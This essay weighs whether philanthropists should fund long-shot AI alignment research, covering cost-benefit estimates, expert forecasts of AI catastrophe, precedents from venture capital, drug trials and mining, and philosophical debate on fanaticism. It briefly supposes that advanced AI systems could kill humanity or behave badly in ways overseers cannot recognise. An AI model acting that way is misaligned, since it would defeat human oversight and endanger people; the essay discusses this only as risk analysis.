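Governments have a stronger case for spending, because they routinely pay far more than $3,500 to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the kind of cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for transport and environmental rules. They avoid relying on future people because they think that argument would require governments to demand sacrifices that voters would not accept, such as cutting Social Security to pay for sealed underground colonies, in return for tiny reductions in risk.

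They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their package of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, with most of the money going to defences against pandemics and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They expect it to cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, because the world has fewer than 9 billion people. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves an expected 181,500 lives across 330 million people. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Agencies derive these values from what people will pay for small reductions in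 their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the costs came at the start and all the benefits at the end, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost.

The assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Using Toby Ord's figures, they estimate the total risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at about 1.85% per decade. The package would have to remove about a twentieth of that risk to meet their cautious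 assumption, and more than a quarter to meet their preferred estimate.

The result doesn't apply to a philanthropist. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is a bargain for a government that values a life at $7 million, but it is more than 20 times GiveWell's cost per life saved. Lifland therefore argues that donors who can give anywhere should compare a grant with the best opportunities in the world rather than with the US government's willingness to pay. AI safety could still be a much better buy than the rest of the package. Its $10 billion would match the safe bet if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.036 percentage points.

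The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument from individuals' willingness to pay in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Jones adds that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, so a programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would be worth $1,000 per person.

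### How likely the catastrophe is

The total risk limits how much any grant can achieve, and recent estimates of it vary widely. Some of the highest come from people who work on the problem. In September 2026 a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and within the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The estimate was a personal judgement and followed a colleague's resignation over similar concerns.

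In 2021, the journalist Tom Chivers likened the worry about AI to a Pascal's mugging. His *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

People who speak out may be more worried than their colleagues, so polls of larger groups are a useful check. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced systems. That is evidence of widespread concern, but not of how likely they think a catastrophe is, since someone could favour a slowdown at a 1% risk or a 50% one.

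Researchers have also tried the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that ran three such rounds in late 2025. It notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make safeguards mandatory.

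For comparison, IDM cites an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The median among 88 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. Both groups answered in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

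The Forecasting Research Institute now polls a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the panel, with 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave separate forecasts for a catastrophe on that scale from any source and for one directly caused by AI.

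Even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the $20 million grant would have to remove only about one 5,300th of the risk to break even. At 3% the share falls to one 42,000th, and at 10% to one 140,000th. It is harder to estimate how much of the risk money can remove, and that can't be worked out from a forecast of the total. Kosonen assumed that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of the risk from AI. In a model of extinction risk in general, Lewis assumed that removing a hundredth would take $1 billion every year for a century.

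If the risk falls within the next ten years, nearly everyone it threatens is alive today. If it is spread over a century, many of the victims would be people not yet born, whom a funder counting only present people must leave out. But a short deadline also lowers the chance that developers will have a new agenda's results in time, which is 20% in the illustrative grant.

### Lives or years of life

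The comparison changes if the funder counts years of life, because GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, while a global catastrophe would kill people of every age. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) uses a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so each person would lose 32.5 years on average. If a child saved by the safe bet gains, say, 60 years, the $20 million buys about 340,000 years of life, and the break-even chance rises to roughly 1 in 760,000. Todd's estimate still exceeds that, but only by a factor of about 1.5. The pessimistic version of the illustrative grant, with its 1-in-a-million chance, beats the safe bet only if the funder counts lives rather than years.

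Lewis's own estimate was much less favourable. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, and his model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life, which 80,000 Hours converts to about $300,000 per life. If each child saved gains 60 years, the safe bet costs about $58 per year of life. Lewis concluded that reducing extinction risk is good value by the standards of health spending in rich countries, but unlikely to be the best option for someone who cares only about present people. 80,000 Hours replied that he had set the risk too low and underestimated what the next billion dollars could do.

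Waiting weakens the case further, because people alive today will grow older and some will die. Judging by Shulman and Thornley's 80% figure, the effect over a decade is modest.

### The next grant may be worse than the average one

All these conversions assume constant returns, so that $20 million buys one 5,000th of what $100 billion would buy. But funders tend to take the best opportunities first. In a newsletter quoted under Lifland's post, Todd suggested that the first percentage point of risk reduction might cost $10 billion, which would make it about 20 times as cost-effective at saving lives as GiveWell's top charities. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, which would make it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities.

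If philanthropists are going to spend tens of billions on these risks anyway, the best projects will probably get money from someone. An extra $20 million, even if granted today, would then pay for something near the bottom of the list. Todd guessed that returns on such projects would be 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion, and said that a donor who cared only about present people could easily prefer malaria nets. His 2017 estimate would no longer favor the grant after a reduction that large. If the grant did a tenth as well as his average, it would save 1,600 lives, the same number as Kosonen's figures give.

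Worldwide spending on AI safety research was about $10 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, and by AlgorithmWatch's count, Open Philanthropy's alignment grants alone came to more than 30 times that in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought AI risk was so hard to reduce that the work might be a better use of money than malaria nets only if donors also valued future people. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money paid for many of those grants, was unconvinced, because Lifland's estimates made the work 4 to 20 times better than the alternative without counting future people. Muehlhauser agreed that the estimates implied this, but thought they overstated how far funding the available projects could reduce AI risk.

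Lifland was less sure that the best opportunities had gone, because alignment had no settled methods and so might never have had any easy early wins to use up. A commenter replying to Lifland agreed, but guessed that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total spending buys about the same reduction in risk. An extra dollar would then do half as much good each time the total doubled, with no sudden drop.

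Other funders may also never get to an unusual agenda. Dewey wanted to fund some of MIRI's work partly because hardly anyone else would, and such a grant doesn't simply add to what other funders are already paying for. But they may have passed over an agenda because they examined it and expected it to fail, in which case it is less likely to succeed than its supporters believe.

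## Venture capital, drug development and mineral exploration as precedents

Supporters of long shots often point out that some industries depend on projects that mostly fail. Coefficient Giving compares its approach to venture capital, in which investors buy shares in young companies and make most of their profit from a few of them. Drug companies and mineral explorers also spend heavily on projects that will probably fail. If a 5% chance of success made a bet Pascalian, much of their business would be Pascalian too.

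### How low the odds are

The odds in each field depend on what counts as success. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, describes a study by the investment firm Correlation Ventures of more than 21,000 venture financings from 2004 to 2013. Almost two thirds lost money, and about 4% returned more than ten times the investment. Evans, in *In praise of failure*, gives somewhat better figures from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture funds. Of just over 7,000 deals between 1985 and 2014, about half lost money, and the 6% that returned at least ten times the investment produced 60% of all the returns.

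Newer data look better but measure something different. Walker (2025), in *What Percent of Series A Startups Become 10x Winners*, followed American start-ups that had raised a Series A, usually their first large round of venture capital. Of those that raised it between 2017 and 2020, 15% are now worth at least ten times as much as they were then. These are valuations on paper, and many of the investors have not yet received any cash.

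Drug development success is usually measured by the chance that a compound entering Phase I, the first trials in people, eventually wins approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that this chance averaged 6.7% between 2014 and 2023. About 47% of drugs got through Phase I, 28% through Phase II and 55% through Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of those that companies then submitted. Multiplying these rates gives the 6.7%. Chancellor (2024), a white paper from the same data provider, gives a figure of 10.4% for 2014, which is where the often-quoted 10% comes from.

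Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, think that multiplying the success rates of each phase can bias the estimate of overall success. They prefer to count how many drugs enter Phase I and how many are approved. The decline in success rates may have stopped, since IQVIA (2026), a health-data company, finds industry-wide rates "holding steady".

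Mineral exploration has the longest odds of the three. *Linking Mineral Systems Models to Quantitative Risk Analysis and Decision-Making in Exploration* (Kreuzer, Etheridge and colleagues, 2008) defines success as finding a deposit that becomes a mine. It gives typical success rates of 0.03% to 0.5% for greenfield projects, which explore new ground, and 1% to 5% for brownfield projects, which explore near known deposits. Resources Victoria's *What Does Minerals Exploration Involve* (2020) gives a similar estimate of one producing mine for every 500 to 1,000 early-stage explorations.

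Success rates in individual places can differ greatly from these averages. *An Empirical Analysis of Progressive Value and Risk of Exploration* (Fallon, 2009) traces the whole history of one gold belt in Western Australia, where companies screened over 200 prospects and established 38 mining sites. That is nearly one in five, although some of the sites were small satellites of larger mines.

An ore discovery also does not always lead to a mine. MinEx Consulting's *Time delay between discovery and development* (2017) counted 4,676 significant discoveries since 1950 and found that companies had turned 45% of them into mines. The eventual share will be higher because some recent discoveries are still awaiting development. MinEx Consulting's *The fingerprint of a successful discovery* found that 52% of 250 copper and gold projects at the feasibility-study stage had stalled, half because of poor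 economics and half because of environmental, social or governance problems. The illustrative grant's 20% allows for a similar gap between technical success and use in alignment research.

### Why the trades can live with these odds

In all three fields, somebody eventually pays for success. A venture fund sells its shares, a drug company sells an approved drug, and an explorer sells the deposit or mines it. This may take a long time. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at ten years in 2025. But investors do eventually learn how much a success was worth in money, and later investors can use that information to correct their estimates.

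Alignment funders may never learn whether a bet made a difference. If they fund an agenda and no catastrophe follows, the agenda may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent. Hurford concedes in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* that the value of reducing existential risk "may never be known". Funders can observe some intermediate results, such as whether a technique works on today's models. Coefficient Giving says that it doesn't fund a project unless it is sure what success would look like, and that its staff forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts. This gives them feedback on the probability that a project succeeds, but almost none on the probability that it makes a difference to whether a catastrophe happens.

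Explorers also pay for projects in stages. Kreuzer and colleagues analysed a real, undrilled copper and gold prospect. They estimated a 6.45% chance that it held a potentially economic deposit, a 30% chance that further drilling would outline enough ore after a promising first hit, and an 85% chance that a feasibility study would then succeed. Together these give a 1.6% chance of a deposit worth mining.

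The first four holes would cost about $0.3 million. The company would spend another $4 million on drilling only if they struck ore, and $10 million on the feasibility study only if that drilling went well. Its expected spending was about $0.75 million, because it would usually stop after the first holes. Kreuzer and colleagues put the project's expected value at $2.6 million, and the owner scheduled the drilling. If the company had needed to commit all $14.3 million in advance, its expected loss would have been about $11 million.

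Drug trials work in much the same way. At Norstella's rates, about 13% of drugs that enter Phase I reach Phase III, so companies drop most failures before they pay for the largest trials.

Alignment funders can also fund in stages, as Open Philanthropy did when it increased its support for MIRI after a favourable review. A first drill hole gives useful evidence about the size of the deposit, but an elegant early theorem or one reviewer's praise is much weaker evidence about whether an agenda will work on an AI more capable than people. The $20 million in the illustrative grant would be a better bet if paid in instalments, provided that the funder could name in advance a result that would make it stop.

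In theory, the trades also punish bad judgement. Investors can withdraw their money from a fund that keeps losing it, and an explorer that never finds anything runs out of cash. Yet CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), an opinion post, claims that roughly 90% of early-stage venture investors do worse after fees than a Nasdaq index fund. It finds little evidence that anyone can reliably pick more of the extreme winners, partly because outcomes are slow and noisy. Kreuzer and colleagues cite studies that found mineral exploration breaks even at best and more likely loses money. MinEx Consulting's *Mineral Deposit Exploration* (2025) puts the current cost at about $200 million per significant discovery. That people keep taking bets at these odds is therefore weak evidence that the bets are good.

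A philanthropist with a large endowment can be wrong for decades without running out of money, and Hurford thinks incentives are noticeably worse in the non-profit world than in venture capital. A high failure rate doesn't show that a funder chooses badly. Evans reports that the best-performing venture funds had more losing deals than the others. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a post on the EA Forum, the best funds' big wins returned about 70 times the investment, against about 20 times for the average fund. Investors can tell a good fund that fails often from a bad one by looking at its winners. If nobody can see which alignment grants succeeded, nobody can tell good grantmakers from bad ones this way.

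### Thirty agendas that share a mistake

A venture fund can survive many failures because it holds many companies that don't all fail for the same reason. *Examining risk in mineral exploration* describes how explorers use what they learn at each stage of work to revise the odds for the next. Alignment funders have far fewer agendas to choose from, and those agendas may share a weakness.

A funder who backs thirty agendas, each with a 5% chance of technical success, has about a 79% chance of at least one success if the outcomes are independent (1 − 0.95^30). If the agendas all succeed or all fail together, the chance is 5%.

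Real agendas probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In a simple model, all thirty fail if one shared assumption is false, and succeed or fail independently if it is true. If the assumption has a 25% chance of being true, each agenda needs a 20% chance of working when it is true to have a 5% chance overall (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05). The table shows how the chance of at least one success falls as the assumption becomes more doubtful.

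| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each agenda's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one of thirty succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 79% |
| 50% | 10% | 48% |
| 25% | 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The expected number of successes is 1.5 in every row. This would partly reassure a venture investor, because two huge winners pay about twice as much as one. But a second solution to the alignment problem is worth much less than the first, so dependence between grants lowers their total expected value for an alignment funder as well as making the result riskier.

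Venture funds also face the problem of bets failing together, in a milder form. Evans notes that the funds that lost nearly everything were concentrated in the dotcom bubble, when investors across the industry were making the same mistake. In alignment, a shared mistake might be to assume that overseers can still recognise bad behaviour in a system more capable than they are.

The model also supports funding some odd agendas. In the row where the assumption has a 25% chance of being true, a thirty-first agenda of the same kind would raise the chance of at least one success by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. An agenda that didn't depend on the assumption and had a 2% chance of success would raise it by 1.5 points. This strengthens Dewey's case for giving MIRI some money despite his 10% estimate.

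Dependence can also extend to the later steps. If advanced AI arrives sooner than expected, all thirty results could be too late. In the worst case, where all the illustrative grants succeed or fail together, thirty of them would cost $600 million and have the same 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe as one. They would save 8 million lives in expectation at $75 each, still far cheaper than the safe bet. With the pessimistic chance of 1 in a million, the cost would be $75,000 per life, more than 20 times that of the safe bet.

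### The philanthropic hits

Coefficient Giving's philanthropic precedents include the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the March of Dimes, a charity that funded Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine despite scepticism among scientists. Its best recent example from its own grants is the biochemist David Baker, whose laboratory at the University of Washington wanted to use machine learning to design proteins. The method was unproven and traditional funders were reluctant to support it for long. Coefficient Giving made the first of several large grants to the laboratory in 2017. The laboratory went on to build widely used design tools, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

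It is less clear that these were long shots when they were funded. Baker was already a leader in his field. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* cites Katharine McCormick's support for the pill as a hit, but reports finding no record that she thought it unlikely to succeed. A project that most experts disliked may still have had a good chance of success, and a funder who saw that deserves credit for judgement rather than for accepting 5% odds.

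The other worry is survivorship bias. Open Philanthropy conceded this in a footnote, but replied that the donors it named would probably have appeared, before their famous gifts, on fairly short lists of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issues, so it had not picked its examples from a huge field. This addresses how many donors there were to choose from, but not how many other grants each of them made, and a foundation the size of Rockefeller's had many chances to make one spectacularly successful grant.

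Coefficient Giving now lists some of its own disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a way of spreading genetic changes through mosquito populations to fight malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved lives. Its support for pandemic preparedness advocacy after COVID-19 gained early momentum, but most of the proposed public funding never came through. It also says that many of its science grants end without materially advancing the field. Most funders are less candid, though a few examples aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

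Hurford tried to estimate the overall return on foundation grants. He proposed taking the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, adding up the good done by their biggest hits, and dividing it by everything they had spent, including on failures. He offered $1,500 to anyone who could do it, then raised the offer to $2,000 for a more detailed version in which he and a colleague would rate 40 grants without knowing who had made them. In August 2017 he reported that the data weren't available. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist typically began after 2000.

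A narrower 2018 study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities did include poor results. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, it compared seven vaccine programmes with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. The smallpox, malaria and rotavirus vaccines were about twice as cost-effective as the nets if 60% of people received them, and the smallpox vaccine was up to 30 times better if credited with full eradication. The other four did considerably worse than the nets, and the Ebola vaccine was 40 times less cost-effective.

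Equal sums spent on all seven would have done more than four times as well as the nets if the 30-fold figure is right, and roughly as well if it isn't. In this example, the case for hits depends on one disease and on how much credit the vaccine research deserves for eradicating it. The Rethink Priorities team warned that different assumptions could change the results significantly.

### What an alignment funder can borrow

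The precedents show that a 5% success probability is not absurd in itself. Drug companies start human trials with about the same odds, and the owner of the copper prospect went ahead with a 1.6% chance. Even the illustrative grant's 1-in-1,000 chance of making the difference is within the range for greenfield exploration, though explorers know that range from counting mines, and exploration is barely profitable.

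The precedents can't show that any particular agenda has a 5% chance. Within mineral exploration, the odds range from 1 in 3,000 on new ground to almost 1 in 5 in Fallon's gold belt, so the industry average is a poor guide to any given site. Alignment has no equivalent of the gold belt, because nobody has yet completed an agenda for aligning systems more capable than people.

Kreuzer and colleagues also show that a neutral-looking guess can easily mislead. In their model, seven steps must all happen for ore to form. Someone who knew nothing about a site and gave each step a 50% chance would get 0.5^7, or about 0.8%, which is well above the chance of striking ore at most early-stage projects that skilled teams select. Kreuzer and colleagues also warn that geologists' own estimates are commonly too optimistic, and that treating linked steps as independent can bias the overall probability.

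Applying the drug industry's 6.7% success rate to alignment research would be a similar mistake. That figure covers only compounds that have already passed laboratory and animal testing, and companies discard many candidates before then. An alignment agenda that hasn't yet produced a method anyone can test on a real system is at a much earlier stage than a drug entering Phase I, so its odds could be much lower.

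## Arguments for and against giving tiny probabilities unlimited weight

An alignment agenda that is further from success than a drug entering Phase I could have a probability of making a difference far below 1 in 1,000. Its supporters could still defend it by pointing to a larger payoff, such as the benefit to everyone who might live in the future. If payoffs can grow without limit, this defence works for any probability above zero. Philosophers disagree about whether it should work, and either answer has consequences most people dislike.

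### What a fanatic accepts

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some finite payoff for which a gamble with that probability of winning is better than having the good for certain. The definition does not specify how big the payoff must be. A fanatic could therefore turn down the illustrative grant because they think a 1-in-1,000 chance requires a payoff of more than 8 billion lives.

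Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000. The donor can buy bednets, which would certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10^100, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should buy the bednets, but concludes that the research is the better option.

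Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) gives a starker example of what fanaticism can require. Humanity can either have hundreds of millions of years of peace and prosperity for certain, or take a 1-in-10^100 chance of something even better and otherwise die out at once. A fanatic has to take the gamble if the better future is good enough.

Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Counting the wrongful convictions and injured patients would show that these judgements are mistaken, but no such count can test a judgement about a probability of 1 in 10^100. The studies therefore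 weaken the intuition against fanaticism without refuting it.

### The devil's tickets

The simplest argument for fanaticism uses a chain of attractive trades. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than 1 chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

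If every swap is an improvement and betterness is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket is better than the first. Avoiding this conclusion requires giving up transitivity or refusing one of the swaps. Wilkinson, who uses a similar chain, concedes that refusing a swap may seem like only a minor drawback.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing to give tiny probabilities unlimited weight has worse implications than it first appears. Suppose someone would not exchange a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. The 10% chance comes from a raffle in which a winning ticket saves 1,000 lives. If the prize were changed so that 99% of winning tickets saved 10,000 lives and the other 1% saved 999, the raffle would seem much better. It would seem better again if those numbers became 100,000 and 998.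 After 1,000 such changes, 1% of winning tickets save nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. Each change seemed like an improvement, but together they amount to the exchange this person refused.

The chain supports the illustrative grant less than it might seem to. Lowering the probability from certainty to 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,900 cuts of 0.1%. The grant's payoff of 8 billion lives is about 1.4 million times that of the safe bet, which works out to 0.2% more lives for each cut. The devil offers 900% more each time, so someone could accept all of his offers and still reject the grant.

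### Ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's main argument adapts an old objection from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Some philosophers held that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare. Critics replied that whether to have a child would then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their welfare counts towards the average.

Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that anyone who rejects fanaticism has the same problem. Suppose the person who refuses to go from 10% to 9.9% must choose between two projects, and doesn't know whether 1,000 additional good lives were lived in ancient Egypt. The table gives illustrative numbers of good lives in each of three possible situations.

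| | 9.9% chance | 0.1% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Project Y | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ancient Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Egypt together | 1 billion + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and Egypt together | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Project X is obviously better than Project Y, since it could save a million times as many lives and is 99 times as likely to succeed. But a non-fanatic who cares about how the whole world turns out must also count lives in Egypt that neither project affects. The choice is then between a 9.9% chance of about a billion lives and a 10% chance of 1,000. By their own rule the first is no better, so they lose their preference for X. Other non-fanatics will draw the line at different figures, but if they accept transitivity, they have to draw it somewhere.

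In the 2022 paper, Wilkinson adds a version about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which historians know less about. If someone is uncertain enough about how much good happened there, even very weak principles of rationality can require them to prefer a gamble to a sure thing. But a non-fanatic can also know that whatever archaeologists discovered would make them stop preferring the gamble, so they would have to pay for years of excavation to reach a conclusion they could already predict.

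Tarsney gives an example in which distant facts do seem relevant. A black hole is about to destroy the Earth, and humanity has time to build only one of two spaceships. Design 1 works only if one theory of physics is true, and Design 2 only if an equally likely rival theory is true. If the first theory is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, and if the second is true, it probably contains none. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer Design 2, because intelligent life is then very likely to survive somewhere. He directs the example at a different premise, but it also weakens the Egyptology objection, because someone who wants the world to contain enough good lives has a reason to care how many it already contains. Still, it is hard to see why a donor today should study Egyptian history before choosing between X and Y.

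### Prizes with no average

The main argument against fanaticism begins with the St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and the player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ..., or 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which exceeds any finite sum even though every prize is finite.

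The usual reply to the puzzle is that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. That solves it for money, but a fanatic can't say that an extra life saved matters less when many others have already been saved. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem affects every fanatical theory, including those that don't use expected value.

The game can also make a fanatic choose badly. Suppose a blue coin decides the value of two tickets. Ticket A saves 8, 16, 32 or more lives, depending on when the coin first lands tails, and Ticket B always saves half as many. Anyone who takes Ticket A sees the result and can then exchange the ticket for a new game with a green coin, which saves 2, 4, 8 or more lives.

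A fanatic who maximises expected lives would make the exchange whatever the result, because the green game's infinite expected value exceeds anything Ticket A could turn out to save, even a million lives. The fanatic can predict this, so choosing Ticket A amounts to choosing the green game. Ticket B offers twice as many lives as the green game at the same odds, so the fanatic takes Ticket B, although keeping Ticket A would have saved twice as many lives however the coin fell.

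A fanatic could try to avoid the trap by resolving in advance to keep Ticket A, but after the coin landed they would have to act against what they then thought best, only because they had planned to. They could also accept that even a rational person will sometimes lose out when there are infinitely many possible prizes. Pointing out that nobody runs such a game helps less, because someone who gives some credence to ever larger futures already faces a gamble of this kind if the sizes grow at least as fast as the probabilities shrink.

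Jeffrey Sanford Russell argues in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) that the Egyptology objection also applies to fanatics. Suppose one project pays out a St Petersburg prize if a separate coin lands heads, and another pays out the same prize if it lands tails. The projects are equally good. Now suppose that ancient Egypt also received an identical prize if the same coin landed heads. The heads project and Egypt together give a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. The tails project and Egypt together give a 1/2 chance of 2, and otherwise the same chances of the same prizes. The tails project is now clearly better, so the fanatic's choice also depends on what happened in ancient Egypt.

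Wilkinson accepts that the argument's original premises contradict each other, but thinks more careful ones can support the same conclusion. One repair is to apply the premises only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Tarsney objects that the reasons for ignoring Egypt had nothing to do with the number of outcomes. If those reasons fail for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, it is unclear why anyone should trust them for gambles with finitely many.

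### A ceiling on utility

The standard way to avoid these games is to bound utility. Expected utility theory replaces each outcome's value with a number called its utility, which rises as outcomes get better, but possibly more and more slowly. If utility also has a ceiling, no gamble can have infinite expected utility.

Suppose, for illustration, that saving x lives has a utility of x ÷ (x + 10 billion). Every extra life adds utility, but the total never reaches 1, so a gamble's expected utility can't exceed its probability of success. The safe bet saves 5,700 lives, which has a utility of about 0.00000057. Any gamble with a probability of success below about 1 in 1.8 million is therefore worse than the safe bet, however many lives it might save. The illustrative grant's 1-in-1,000 chance of success is far above this threshold. Saving 8 billion lives has a utility of about 0.44, so the grant's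 expected utility is about 0.00044, nearly 800 times that of the safe bet.

The drawback is that the limit depends on whether the funder counts people who lived in the past. Including roughly 100 billion of them in x moves the limit from 1 in 1.8 million to about 1 in 19 million. A 1-in-10-million gamble that no prize could justify then becomes acceptable if the prize is large enough, even though the gamble hasn't changed. This is the Egyptology objection again. Beckstead and Thomas add that if the world were already close enough to the ceiling, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would count as a trivial gain. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, because another year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

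### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney argues that a rule forbidding fanaticism would need to cover small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. A voter makes a fairly likely victory very slightly more likely, rather than turning a certain defeat into a slim chance of victory. Similarly, the illustrative grant might cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. None of the outcomes is improbable, but the gamble looks just as fanatical if the change is small enough.

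An anti-fanatic in this broader sense holds that some sure benefit is always better than a small enough change in the probability of any other outcome, whatever the stakes. Tarsney shows that this view leads to circular preferences. Imagine 1,000 boxes containing 1,000 lives, 999, 998, and so on down to 1. One box will open at random and save the lives inside. A dealer offers to empty the fullest box and then add one life to every box. Someone who prefers one extra life for certain to any 1-in-1,000 change in the probability of another outcome accepts. The boxes now contain the same numbers as before in a different order, and the dealer repeats the offer. After 1,000 trades, each of which seemed an improvement, every box contains exactly what it did at the start.

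With a limit of 1 in a trillion, the circle would take a trillion trades, so nobody would ever complete it, but Tarsney still considers it a serious problem. Bounded utility avoids the circle only because it allows some choices that look fanatical. Suppose someone thinks the future's value will be close to the upper bound unless humanity dies out. Saving a few thousand lives would then add almost nothing to the value they expect, so even a minute cut in the risk of extinction could be worth more.

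By 2026 Tarsney had concluded that full fanaticism is irrational because of the St Petersburg cases, that full anti-fanaticism is irrational because it leads to circular preferences, and that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes in between. A person may set the ceiling on utility so high that they act like a fanatic in any realistic case, or low enough that they turn down most long shots. They may also have no settled preference between some long shots and sure things, as long as their choices over time don't add up to a worse gamble than one they could have had. So two funders can disagree about a 1-in-a-trillion grant without either being irrational, but this view gives little help to a funder deciding which of them to follow.

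### How much survival is worth

How much this dispute matters in practice depends on the size of the stakes. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the stakes are much smaller than advocates of reducing existential risk tend to assume, particularly if those advocates are right that the risk is high.

In the simplest of his models, every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity will probably not last long even if it survives this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, so even removing the risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

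The stakes can be enormous if the danger is temporary, an idea known as the time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth only 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1% instead, and a tenth of a century if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries. Thorstad compares the 50-century case to facing a 20% chance of dying every day for a year, where it would make more sense to enjoy the time left than to spend everything on surviving today.

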